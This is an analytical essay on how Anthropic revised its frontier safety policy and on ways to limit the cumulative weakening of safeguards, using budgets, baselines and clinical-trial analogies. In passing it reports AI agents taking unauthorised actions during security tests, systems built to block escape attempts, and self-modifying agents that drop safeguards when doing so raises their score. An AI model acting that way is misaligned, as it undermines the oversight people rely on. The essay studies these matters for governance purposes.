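In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing and releasing AI models if its safeguards could not keep up with what the models could do. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a frontier safety framework that no outsider could enforce and that the company could rewrite with its board's approval. SB 53 has since made it illegal to break a published framework, but not to change one. Anthropic had changed its framework eight times by July 2026 and published reasons for nearly every change, which provides an unusually detailed record of how a company treats a limit that only it can enforce.

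### Eight revisions

Anthropic's original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a set level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

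The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and on the company's public log of updates.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First version | Created the duty to pause | Dangers might emerge quickly after it wrote the policy |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Testing interval of six months instead of three; fewer fixed test methods; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Loosened on testing, tightened by the new threshold and new reports | Frequent deadlines crowded out better tests, and fixed methods went out of date |
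| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more duty to write the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Loosened | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats didn't depend on theft |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with public safety goals and regular risk reports | Removed the unilateral duty to pause, added duties to report | One company's pause could leave the world less safe |
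| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Little change | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tightened | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; new rules for reports on single models | Unclear from the changelog | To track the threat more closely |
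| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research; unredacted risk reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; duty to disclose redactions | Mostly loosened | The threshold was hard to define, and some material was too sensitive for everyone |

### Small steps before the rewrite

Version 2.0 followed a review of the policy's first year. Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval between rounds to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That may be true, and a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would still have triggered a round sooner. But Anthropic added three months to the interval when a three-day delay justified adding only a few days.

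The first version of the policy had called for a sixfold safety buffer in scale between the models Anthropic tested and the point at which they would become dangerous. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish that buffer. It concluded that nobody could yet predict buffers with confidence, and version 2.0 asked only for informal estimates.

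Until March 2025, Anthropic's policy also required it to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Such a requirement makes a company set its limits before it has a model it wants to release. Anthropic removed the requirement in version 2.1 of the policy as needlessly complex.

The timing of version 2.2 is awkward for Anthropic. In May 2025, the same month it first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, the company excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, not from an employee stealing the model. This is plausible, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023.

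Part of version 2.0 was a justified correction by the foreseen-facts test, because new research had made some of the prescribed methods obsolete and nobody could have known in advance which ones. The longer interval between tests, the weaker security standard and the decision to drop the requirement to write tests early look more like small steps in a series. The buffer is harder to classify, because Anthropic may have learned only by trying that it couldn't measure one. But without a measurable buffer it had a reason to test more often, and the same revision lengthened the interval between tests.

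Anthropic's promise to pause survived all three revisions of its safety policy, which also added thresholds and reports. Nobody could tell from the changelogs alone whether the company's overall safety margin was smaller in May 2025 than in September 2023.

### The end of the unilateral pause

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

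Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry but won't commit to alone. The two can differ widely. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to show that even well-resourced attackers couldn't steal or misuse the models. Its own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of its AI development, assess its models' behaviour, and publish what it finds.

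The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, its term for those that cross the research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then match their safeguards before continuing.

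Neither of the policy's duties to delay applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by delaying. One duty requires a clear lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could seldom be sure of having one. The other duty doesn't apply if even one competitor has weak safeguards.

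Anthropic's earlier policy also had a way out, in its clause about competitors with weaker safeguards, but version 3.0 reversed the default. Previously, Anthropic had to keep to its safeguards unless it could point to a competitor's conduct. Now the duty to delay applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about competitors, so uncertainty about them favours going ahead rather than caution. Anthropic made this change before facing the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others press on with weak protections. It still writes in version 3.4 that this situation "has not yet arisen".

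It did add other duties. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and it must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on that comparison, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. These rules make it harder to excuse a risk by comparing it with a baseline that keeps shifting. But each report has to describe how safeguards have changed since the previous report, so a reader who wanted to detect drift would have to go back to the first one.

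### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic (2026) defended the change by assessing what the old policy had achieved. It said the policy had pushed the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests to comply with ASL-3. It also said OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

Other hopes had failed. Anthropic found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were available before the studies ended. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND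 report that describes protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have formally kept its pledge by defining the later safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favour, because critics can object to a change made openly.

Its main argument was that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses influence and can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

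The strength of this argument depends on how others would respond. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 6% if Anthropic carries on. If it pauses and nobody follows, the risk rises to 10%, and if the others follow, it falls to 2%. Let q be the chance that they follow. A pause then lowers the risk only if

2q + 10(1 − q) < 6,

which means that q must be above one half. The figures are invented, but they show what the two sides disagree about. Anthropic treats q as low. Some of its critics reply that the company can itself raise q, for instance by keeping a costly promise in public or by telling governments that a pause is possible and desirable.

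Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had advocated if-then commitments for years, also defended the rewrite. He had always regarded the first policy as an early attempt at a new kind of risk management, which he expected to change fundamentally. In his view, companies' policies were mainly a testbed for regulation. Once several developers had adopted a safeguard, a government could more easily require it of everyone, even if no company's promise was ironclad. But there was much less political will for this than he had hoped. He also worried that the old policy gave staff a motive to conclude that a model fell just short of dangerous, because declaring it dangerous would oblige the company to stop.

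The last point is a real weakness of pause commitments with vague triggers. It is at least as good a reason for having someone other than the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold as it is for dropping the pause.

### Whether the policy tied Anthropic to the mast

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the new system as more flexible. Someone at the company said it avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The dispute became most bitter over whether the old policy had bound the company in this way.

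Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have got that impression, and that Anthropic was responsible for it. But he said his own writing had presented if-then commitments as a route to regulation and had discussed escape clauses in case less careful competitors were catching up. He also said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

One critic answered that Anthropic employees had used the image of the mast more than a dozen times and had urged people to hold the company to the policy. The critic added that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that. Another critic said that people had relied on the pledge when they chose where to work, and had expected later versions to adjust the safeguards, not to remove the rule that gave them force. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy had stated clearly when the company would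 pause, and that whether the company might later change the policy was a separate question. The first critic rejected this defence, arguing that a promise isn't a commitment if its maker can cancel it at any time.

Both sides confuse binding precommitment with resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan one could abandon. Anthropic's policy was never a binding precommitment, since the board that adopted it could amend it. Any employee who compared it to Ulysses tying himself to the mast was wrong about how it worked, however sincere. But a resolute chooser still has a duty to keep to its plan unless it learns something it couldn't have foreseen. Anthropic was therefore able to drop the pledge, but it may not have had a good enough reason to do so.

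By its own account, Anthropic had foreseen much of what it cited. It writes that in 2023 it recognised that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", but Anthropic also knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and the argument applied to a race then as much as in 2026.

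The ambiguity of the thresholds is more plausibly a new fact, because Anthropic says it underestimated how large the problem would be. But this would have justified lower thresholds, a wider margin around them or an outside judge, and it doesn't explain why a company that had clearly crossed a threshold should be free to carry on. The slow pace of government is the hardest reason to assess, because Anthropic could have foreseen that governments might fail to act, but perhaps not that politics would turn so sharply against safety rules.

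Version 3.0 was an open reversal rather than drift, since Anthropic announced it, argued for it and named what it was giving up. It wasn't simply a correction either, because most of Anthropic's reasons fail the foreseen-facts test. The earlier small revisions may still have made the reversal easier. By February 2026, Anthropic no longer had to define tests for the next safety level in advance, and its later levels remained largely undefined, so it was less clear exactly what the company was abandoning.

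### A threshold that kept moving

The new policy relied heavily on one threshold, for AI that automates AI research, and Anthropic redefined that threshold twice within five months. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation.

Dramatic acceleration means doubling the rate of progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, and compute would grow 81-fold. Version 3.1 made clear that this refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity.

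Version 3.4 considered a case in which AI tools triple the rate of progress, but progress would have slowed to a third of its old rate without them. The overall rate is then the same as before, although research depends heavily on AI. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might well continue without accelerating. This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but it also means that a company could hand over most of its research to AI without triggering the policy's strictest provisions.

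Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic announced in the autumn that it had met the threshold. Around the same time METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The announcement is good evidence that Anthropic changed the definition to correct it, not to stay below the threshold. But meeting the threshold triggered only modest requirements under version 3.4. Anthropic has to obtain an outside review if it redacts so much of its risk report that readers can't judge its conclusions, and it has to delay only in the two situations that depend on its competitors.

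Anthropic used to let all regular-clearance staff read its unredacted reports, but then decided to show them to at least 200 employees instead. This was another, smaller compromise that looks acceptable on its own. Anthropic had real secrets to protect, and 200 readers are still a lot. But the company gave its own growth as a reason, which it could surely have foreseen, and fewer people can now check a published report against the full one.

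### Four companies, according to one index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

Among the clauses about competitors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, OpenAI's is the strictest as written. It let the company lower its own safeguards in response to a competitor, but only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's version 3.0 resembles Google DeepMind's approach, since its duty to delay depends on evidence about other developers.

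For the index, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

The finding about pledges is credible where readers can check it against published frameworks, as they can for Anthropic, but it is a limited measure of drift. The institute campaigned for a pause on large AI experiments in 2023, so it isn't a neutral judge of companies that decline to pause. Its key findings group "weakened" pledges with "voided" ones and don't identify the clauses that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta changed, so readers can't tell whether those changes were small steps or open reversals. The grades also don't track the pledges closely. The institute urged Anthropic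 to reverse version 3.0 of its safety framework, but in the same edition it gave Anthropic the highest framework grade of any company, a B−, and left its overall grade at the previous winter's C+.

The index also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all recently expressed support for a possible slowdown or pause. Each made it conditional on several companies in several countries stopping together, and none offered to stop first. The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before several companies did stop some of their work.

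### Restraint without a pledge

Anthropic had already held back a model that spring, Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities without human guidance. The company released a more heavily safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public only in June. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds.

After its agents took unauthorised actions during security tests, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training, and that OpenAI had said it paused some model work over safety concerns. These pauses followed visible failures. NASA also stopped for an obvious threat, the cracked fuel duct, but still flew with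 damaged O-rings.

Some of the safeguards that followed may last longer than the pauses. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced monitoring tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. If the teams can't resolve the alert in that time, the tools pause the work automatically. Work therefore stops unless someone shows that it is safe to continue, which is the burden of proof NASA's managers failed to maintain the night before Challenger's launch. The protection could still weaken if staff got used to clearing alerts quickly. Anthropic built a similar system to block escape attempts, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

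Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, without an incident to prompt it, when it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin reports that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

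Many headlines called this a pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down instead. He presents Anthropic's measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. He had explained in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

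The effect of the delay is disputed. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he suspects this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, because a company that launches late can lose business while its research advances almost as fast as before.

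Lifland expects more from another measure. Constantin reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model help develop its successors. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this wait as AI took over more of the research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so here again Anthropic asks more of the whole industry than it will promise alone. Lifland's group wants an immediate pause in AI research. His figures also come from a model with wide uncertainty, so they are better for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

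The company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News. One day's trading, less than two weeks after the shares first went on sale, is weak evidence of how restraint affects a company, but it does not support the fear that slowing down alone must do a company serious harm.

The November delay weakens the prediction that Anthropic would never hold back once it had dropped its pledge. Version 3.1 had stated that the company could pause whenever it saw fit, and it did. But the delay doesn't restore the rules that version 3.0 removed, which specified when Anthropic had to stop. The company now decides when to start a delay and when it is satisfied enough to end one. A harder test would be a January in which its safety work had fallen short and a competitor had just released a better model.

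### What outsiders can see

To judge whether these changes have used up too much of the margin, someone has to know how much is left. In a review published in October 2026, METR tried to find out by assessing Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

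If a safety margin consists mostly of the models' limitations, it shrinks as models improve, even if nobody loosens a rule. Anthropic could have kept its 2023 policy unchanged and still lost that margin. So the changelogs are useful for judging whether a company keeps its word, but they are a poor guide to how safe it is.

Published reports can also mislead. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider relying on the public version would have overestimated the safety margin.

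Outside review can also come too late to affect a decision. Under version 3.4, Anthropic sends its report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, and asks for their comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy have already approved the report. Anthropic says that it will try to have reviewers finish before the board considers the report, and that it may later require this.

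In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, regardless of what its competitors did. The evaluators have since begun, and they could notice a safeguard weakening between reports. Amodei wants them to report incidents and check whether the company keeps its commitments, but they have no power to stop a training run.

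## Bounded horizons, or judging a fixed series as a whole

The self-torturer knows from the first week that his dial ends at 1,000. His series has a bounded horizon, meaning it is fixed and has a known end, so he can judge it as a whole before he accepts the first payment. Nobody at Anthropic, by contrast, can know how many more times the company will revise its safety policy. An institution could try to put itself in the self-torturer's position by deciding in advance how many compromises it will make, or how much risk they may add in total.

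"Horizon" can also mean how far ahead someone looks, and a short horizon in this sense is part of the problem. A myopic self-torturer looks only one step ahead and ends at 1,000, even though his series has a fixed end. A fixed end can therefore help only someone who takes it into account, and even then it does not always help.

### What a last offer changes

Arntzenius and colleagues describe a man in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. As his day in Hell ends, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and he accepts again. God repeats the offer every evening and he always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell, earning days in Heaven that he never uses. They say his mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later ones he will accept.

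Now suppose that God will make only ten offers and the man knows it. If he accepts them all, he spends ten days in Hell and twenty in Heaven. Accepting every offer is his best policy here, although it ruined him when the series was endless.

A limit also solves Satan's Apple. Suppose Satan cuts the apple into 1,000 equal pieces, each worth 0.001 to Eve, and she must leave the Garden if she takes more than 100. As before, expulsion reduces her total by 10. With 100 pieces she has 0.1. The next piece would take her to 0.101 − 10, or about −9.9, so it is not worth taking. Satan can no longer truthfully tell her that each piece is worth taking whatever else she takes, because a piece is not worth taking if she takes exactly 100 others.

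Eve also has to know the limit. If she knew only that it was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, eating the first piece would carry a 0.1% chance of expulsion. The expected loss would be 0.01 and the gain only 0.001, so she should leave the apple alone.

Making a series finite removes the problem of an endless supply of better options, but not the problem of cyclic preferences. Eve scores all her options on a single scale, so in a finite series at least one must have the highest score. The self-torturer's series already has a known end, but it is still puzzling because no setting on his dial resembles Eve's 101st piece. His preferences run in a circle, so none of the 1,001 settings is best.

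### Working back from the last setting

A sophisticated self-torturer can still use the end of the dial to predict what he will do. Suppose, for simplicity, that he prefers the higher of two settings when they are fewer than 300 apart and the lower one otherwise, and that a refusal is final.

He can work backwards from the end, as the sophisticated company did with its test days. With a top setting of 1,000, he would stop at 700, because going on would take him to 1,000, which is 300 higher. He would stop at 400 because going on would take him to 700, and at 100 because going on would take him to 400. So the first offer, at 0, is a choice between staying at 0 and ending at 100, and he accepts it.

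| Top setting | Settings at which he would stop | Where he ends | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700, 400, 100 | 100 | $1 million |
| 1,199 | 899, 599, 299 | 299 | $2.99 million |
| 1,200 | 900, 600, 300, 0 | 0 | Nothing |

He never gets past 299, however long the dial is, so foresight protects him from the worst outcome. But where he stops depends on exactly where the dial ends. Adding setting 1,200 to a dial that ended at 1,199 costs him $2.99 million, although he would never have gone near that setting.

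Few institutions know their last step this precisely, and the last step can change. Suppose that whenever the self-torturer stops, the device's maker adds 199 settings and renews the offer, and the self-torturer always believes the new top setting is final. The first addition takes him from 100 to 299, and the fourth takes him to 896. A company that plans carefully for its last round of cuts, then discovers there will be another, could go too far in the same way.

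He would do even worse if he always looked exactly one year ahead. He would never consider a setting more than 52 above his own, would prefer each one he considered to his current setting, and would go all the way to 1,000. Under the EU Code, companies are supposed to assess their frameworks against the models they expect over the next 12 months. That window also moves forward each year, so assessments that made no comparison with earlier years could miss a decline in safety over many years.

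According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some money pumps work on people with cyclic preferences even if they correctly foresee every offer.

### Deciding many cases together

Another approach is to treat the steps as a single decision. The psychiatrist George Ainslie calls this bundling and argues that it is how people with present bias resist temptation.

The manager who keeps planning to run a final safety check, and keeps skipping it, would run it if she decided about several releases together. On the Wednesday before a release, skipping the check is worth 6/3, or 2.00, to her, and running it is worth 10/6, or 1.67, so she would rather skip it. If she has a release every ten days and decides about this one and the next three together, skipping all four checks is worth 2.90 and running all four is worth 2.95, so she runs them. Her bias towards early rewards is strong only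 for the nearest release, and the other three releases outweigh it.

If she waits until Friday, bundling is nearly useless. Skipping the check is then worth 6 and running it only 2.5, and she would have to include more than 10,000 later releases to make running the checks worth more than skipping them, so she needs to decide on the whole series before the temptation is close.

Some experimental evidence supports bundling. The psychologists Kirby and Guastello let students choose between a sum of money now and a larger sum a week later. The students took the larger sum more often when they chose for five weeks at once than when they chose week by week. When the experimenters suggested to the week-by-week group that their current choice might indicate what they would do later, those students also took the larger sum more often, but the effect was smaller.

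That smaller effect matters because people can rarely make five weeks of choices at once, so they have to see today's choice as a precedent. Ainslie and his colleague John Monterosso imagine an angel who tells a smoker that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She then has no reason to refuse today's cigarette, and the same is true if the angel tells her that she will never smoke again. Refusing seems worth the effort only while her future is in doubt and today's choice may affect it.

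Bundling is weak because people find reasons to treat today as an exception. Someone who breaks a diet at Thanksgiving may not count it as a precedent, and a manager can treat a release the same way when a large customer is waiting for it.

The self-torturer has no present bias, but he could use a related device. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that people can give an act symbolic value. After ten advances, the self-torturer might start to see the next one as standing for all the others, and the thought of setting 1,000 would put him off setting 11. This would stop him at 10, but it would have worked just as well at 0, and it works only while he keeps seeing one small advance as something much larger.

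Economists use the term "choice bracketing" for how people group decisions when comparing options. Judging each cut alone is narrow bracketing, and judging all the cuts together is broad bracketing. Bracketing somewhat more broadly may not change the outcome. In the test-period example, the company will give up as many as 24 days for the resulting gains. If its board considered cuts in blocks of ten days, it would accept a cut from 60 days to 50, then to 40, and would still reach ten. The board would refuse only if it considered blocks of at least 25 days.

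### An allowance for error

Medical researchers have long had to limit the total effect of many separate decisions. In a clinical trial, they may want to check the results while patients are still joining, so that they can stop early if a treatment clearly works. Each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and each check uses a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. According to Stuart Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, the chance of at least one false positive is 14% with five checks, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. Five independent tests would give 23%, but the figure is lower here because each check includes the patients from the earlier ones.

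The remedy is to fix the total first and divide it among the looks. *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* compares the 5% allowance to $5 in a bank account. Researchers might spend $1 at each of three early looks and $2 at the end. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe three common ways to divide the allowance over five looks. Pocock's method requires a result below about 1.6% at every look, compared with 5% in a trial with a single test. Peto's requires a result below 0.1% at the first four looks and 5% at the last. The O'Brien-Fleming method is very strict at first and loosens to about 4% at the last look.

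A Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots in stroke patients used such a limit. The researchers planned to enroll 690 patients and set a threshold of 1.25% for their first look at the data. After 174 patients the result was 0.4%, which was below the threshold, so they stopped enrolling.

AI agents that rewrite their own instructions have the same problem, but without a final review. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares an agent that keeps every change that raises its score to a researcher who tests many ideas on the same data and publishes the winners. When no real improvement was available, agents with this rule still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those changes did not help. A stricter test stopped nearly all of the unhelpful changes. But it limits the chance of error for each change separately, so a hundred useless proposals at a 5% limit could still produce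 five mistakes on average.

ZayxShawn objects to a fixed total because an agent would have to know the number of tests in advance. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, avoid this with a series of shrinking allowances. If δ is the total chance of error that the designers will accept, the k-th test may use

δ / [k(k + 1)].

The first n allowances add up to δ × n/(n + 1), which never reaches δ however long the series lasts. If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. An institution can therefore set a limit on the total error it will allow without knowing when its series will end.

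Shrinking the allowance in this way makes tests miss more real improvements. For one size of improvement, Wu and colleagues calculate that a test with a 5% allowance would detect it 29% of the time, and a test with the tenth allowance in the shrinking series less than 5% of the time. In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, a quick screening test let through at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The shrinking budget let through none but needed about nine times as many evaluations. Giving every test the full 5% also let through none, and it needed fewer evaluations than the shrinking budget. In other simulations, the shrinking budget prevented more errors than separate tests, but nearly all of the additional errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that made no difference.

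These budgets, like the significance test in So and colleagues' study, offer little protection when deleting a safeguard really raises the agent's score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies a similar budget to an agent that edits its own harness. The system rejects every edit once the budget runs out, but Sengupta does not prove that the whole arrangement is safe.

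### A budget for the 60-day test

To protect its safety margin, a company would have to limit the total harm that its cuts might do. Suppose the board in the test-period example expects fifty releases and allows all cuts together to add at most 5 percentage points of risk. Suppose also that each day cut from the test period adds 0.02 percentage points to the risk of every release it affects.

The number of points a cut uses depends on how many releases it affects. A day cut before the first release affects all fifty, so it uses 1 point. The second cut affects 49 releases and uses 0.98 points, and the next three use 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92. Together the five cuts use 4.8 points. A sixth would use 0.9, so the board refuses it, and the test stays at 55 days. The remaining 0.2 points are enough to cut one more day, but only for the last ten releases. Without a budget, fifty cuts would have used 25.5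 points.

Adding up the risks this way can overstate the chance of at least one disaster but never understates it, even if the risks are not independent. The manager who asks for a cut also has to say how long it will last, which a limit on each cut would not require.

Expiring waivers apply the same idea without a calculation. If a cut lapses after a set number of releases, the lost day returns unless someone argues for cutting it again. In the earlier case, fifty permanent cuts each added 0.1 percentage points to the risk of every later release, and the chance of a disaster was about 73%. If each cut lapsed after five releases, at most five would be in force at once, and the chance would be about 21%.

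Expiry works only if renewal takes real effort. Otherwise a temporary waiver can become permanent in practice, as happened with NASA's O-ring constraint. The company must also keep enough testers for the longer test while it runs the shorter one, so that it can restore the day.

### Comparing with the original

A budget counts what an institution has lost since some starting point, and it fails if the starting point moves. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) gives an example. An outside program checked each rule that an agent proposed for its own behaviour. Of 383 rejections based on replayed tasks, 211 were of rules that would have fixed one failure but made protected behaviour worse. Performance still declined as individually approved rules accumulated.

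In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) tested several starting points in simulations of software that diagnoses patients. Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the decline that can result when each new treatment only has to be nearly as good as the last. In the first simulation, each update got slightly worse at either detecting disease or recognising healthy patients, and improved by a smaller amount at the other. In the second, the updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the final software detected.

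| What each update had to match | Updates that mostly got worse | Updates that improved, then varied |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version, with a limit on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing each new version with the last one allowed the decline in the first simulation. Comparing it with the original prevented that decline but did badly in the second simulation, because software that had become much better than the original could lose most of its gains and still pass. The third policy did nearly as well as the best alternative in both columns. Similarly, a company that later doubled the quality of its 60-day test would need to protect that improvement as well as the original standard.

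American law already fixes the baseline for comparing some medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make listed changes to a device without a new application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The FDA's current guidance for AI products is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Manufacturers often seek clearance for a device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, the U.S. Code (2022) allows comparison only with the version cleared before any changes under that plan. This prevents a chain of planned changes from becoming the new standard, although a new clearance would presumably start another chain.

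Rules for frontier AI have less of this. SB 53 and the EU Code require yearly reviews, but neither limits how far successive revisions may loosen a framework in total or makes loosened rules expire. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a partial equivalent. It called for new tests once effective compute had grown fourfold, however small the individual increases, but the count restarted after each round of tests.

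### How a budget can fail

The figure of 0.02 points for a lost day was invented, and a real company might have no way to estimate it. If the risk jumps once the period falls below some unknown length, each early cut will seem to add little risk. METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk from its models, and a company in that position could exceed its risk budget without knowing it. The board could instead cap the lost days at fifteen in total, which is equivalent to the 45-day minimum and easier to check than a risk budget.

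Even a measurable risk may change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier methods for limiting errors over a series of updates work only if the data come from the same population throughout. Feng and colleagues had earlier found that when conditions changed so that poor updates sometimes looked good, their policy of comparing with every approved version ended with a sensitivity of 63%, while software that never changed ended at 77%. AI companies change their models, tools and users all the time, so they would have to keep revising how much of the risk budget each safety cut uses, and people who want a cut will argue for a lower figure.

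Budgets also get refilled. Under a lifetime budget, the allowance for each new change eventually shrinks until almost nothing can pass, which statisticians call alpha-death. To avoid this, Feng and colleagues restore the allowance used by each test after about fifteen steps. Their policy limits bad approvals to an average of 0.2 in any period of that length, but that could still allow two or three over 200 steps. Wu and colleagues warn that restarting a system must not silently reset its count. A company could reset its own count by calling its next model a new generation or its next framework a complete rewrite.

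Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic rules in between. A company could refill the budget only at these reviews, and require the reviewers to compare current practice with the earliest version as well as the latest. Otherwise the budget would shift a little each time, as other standards do.

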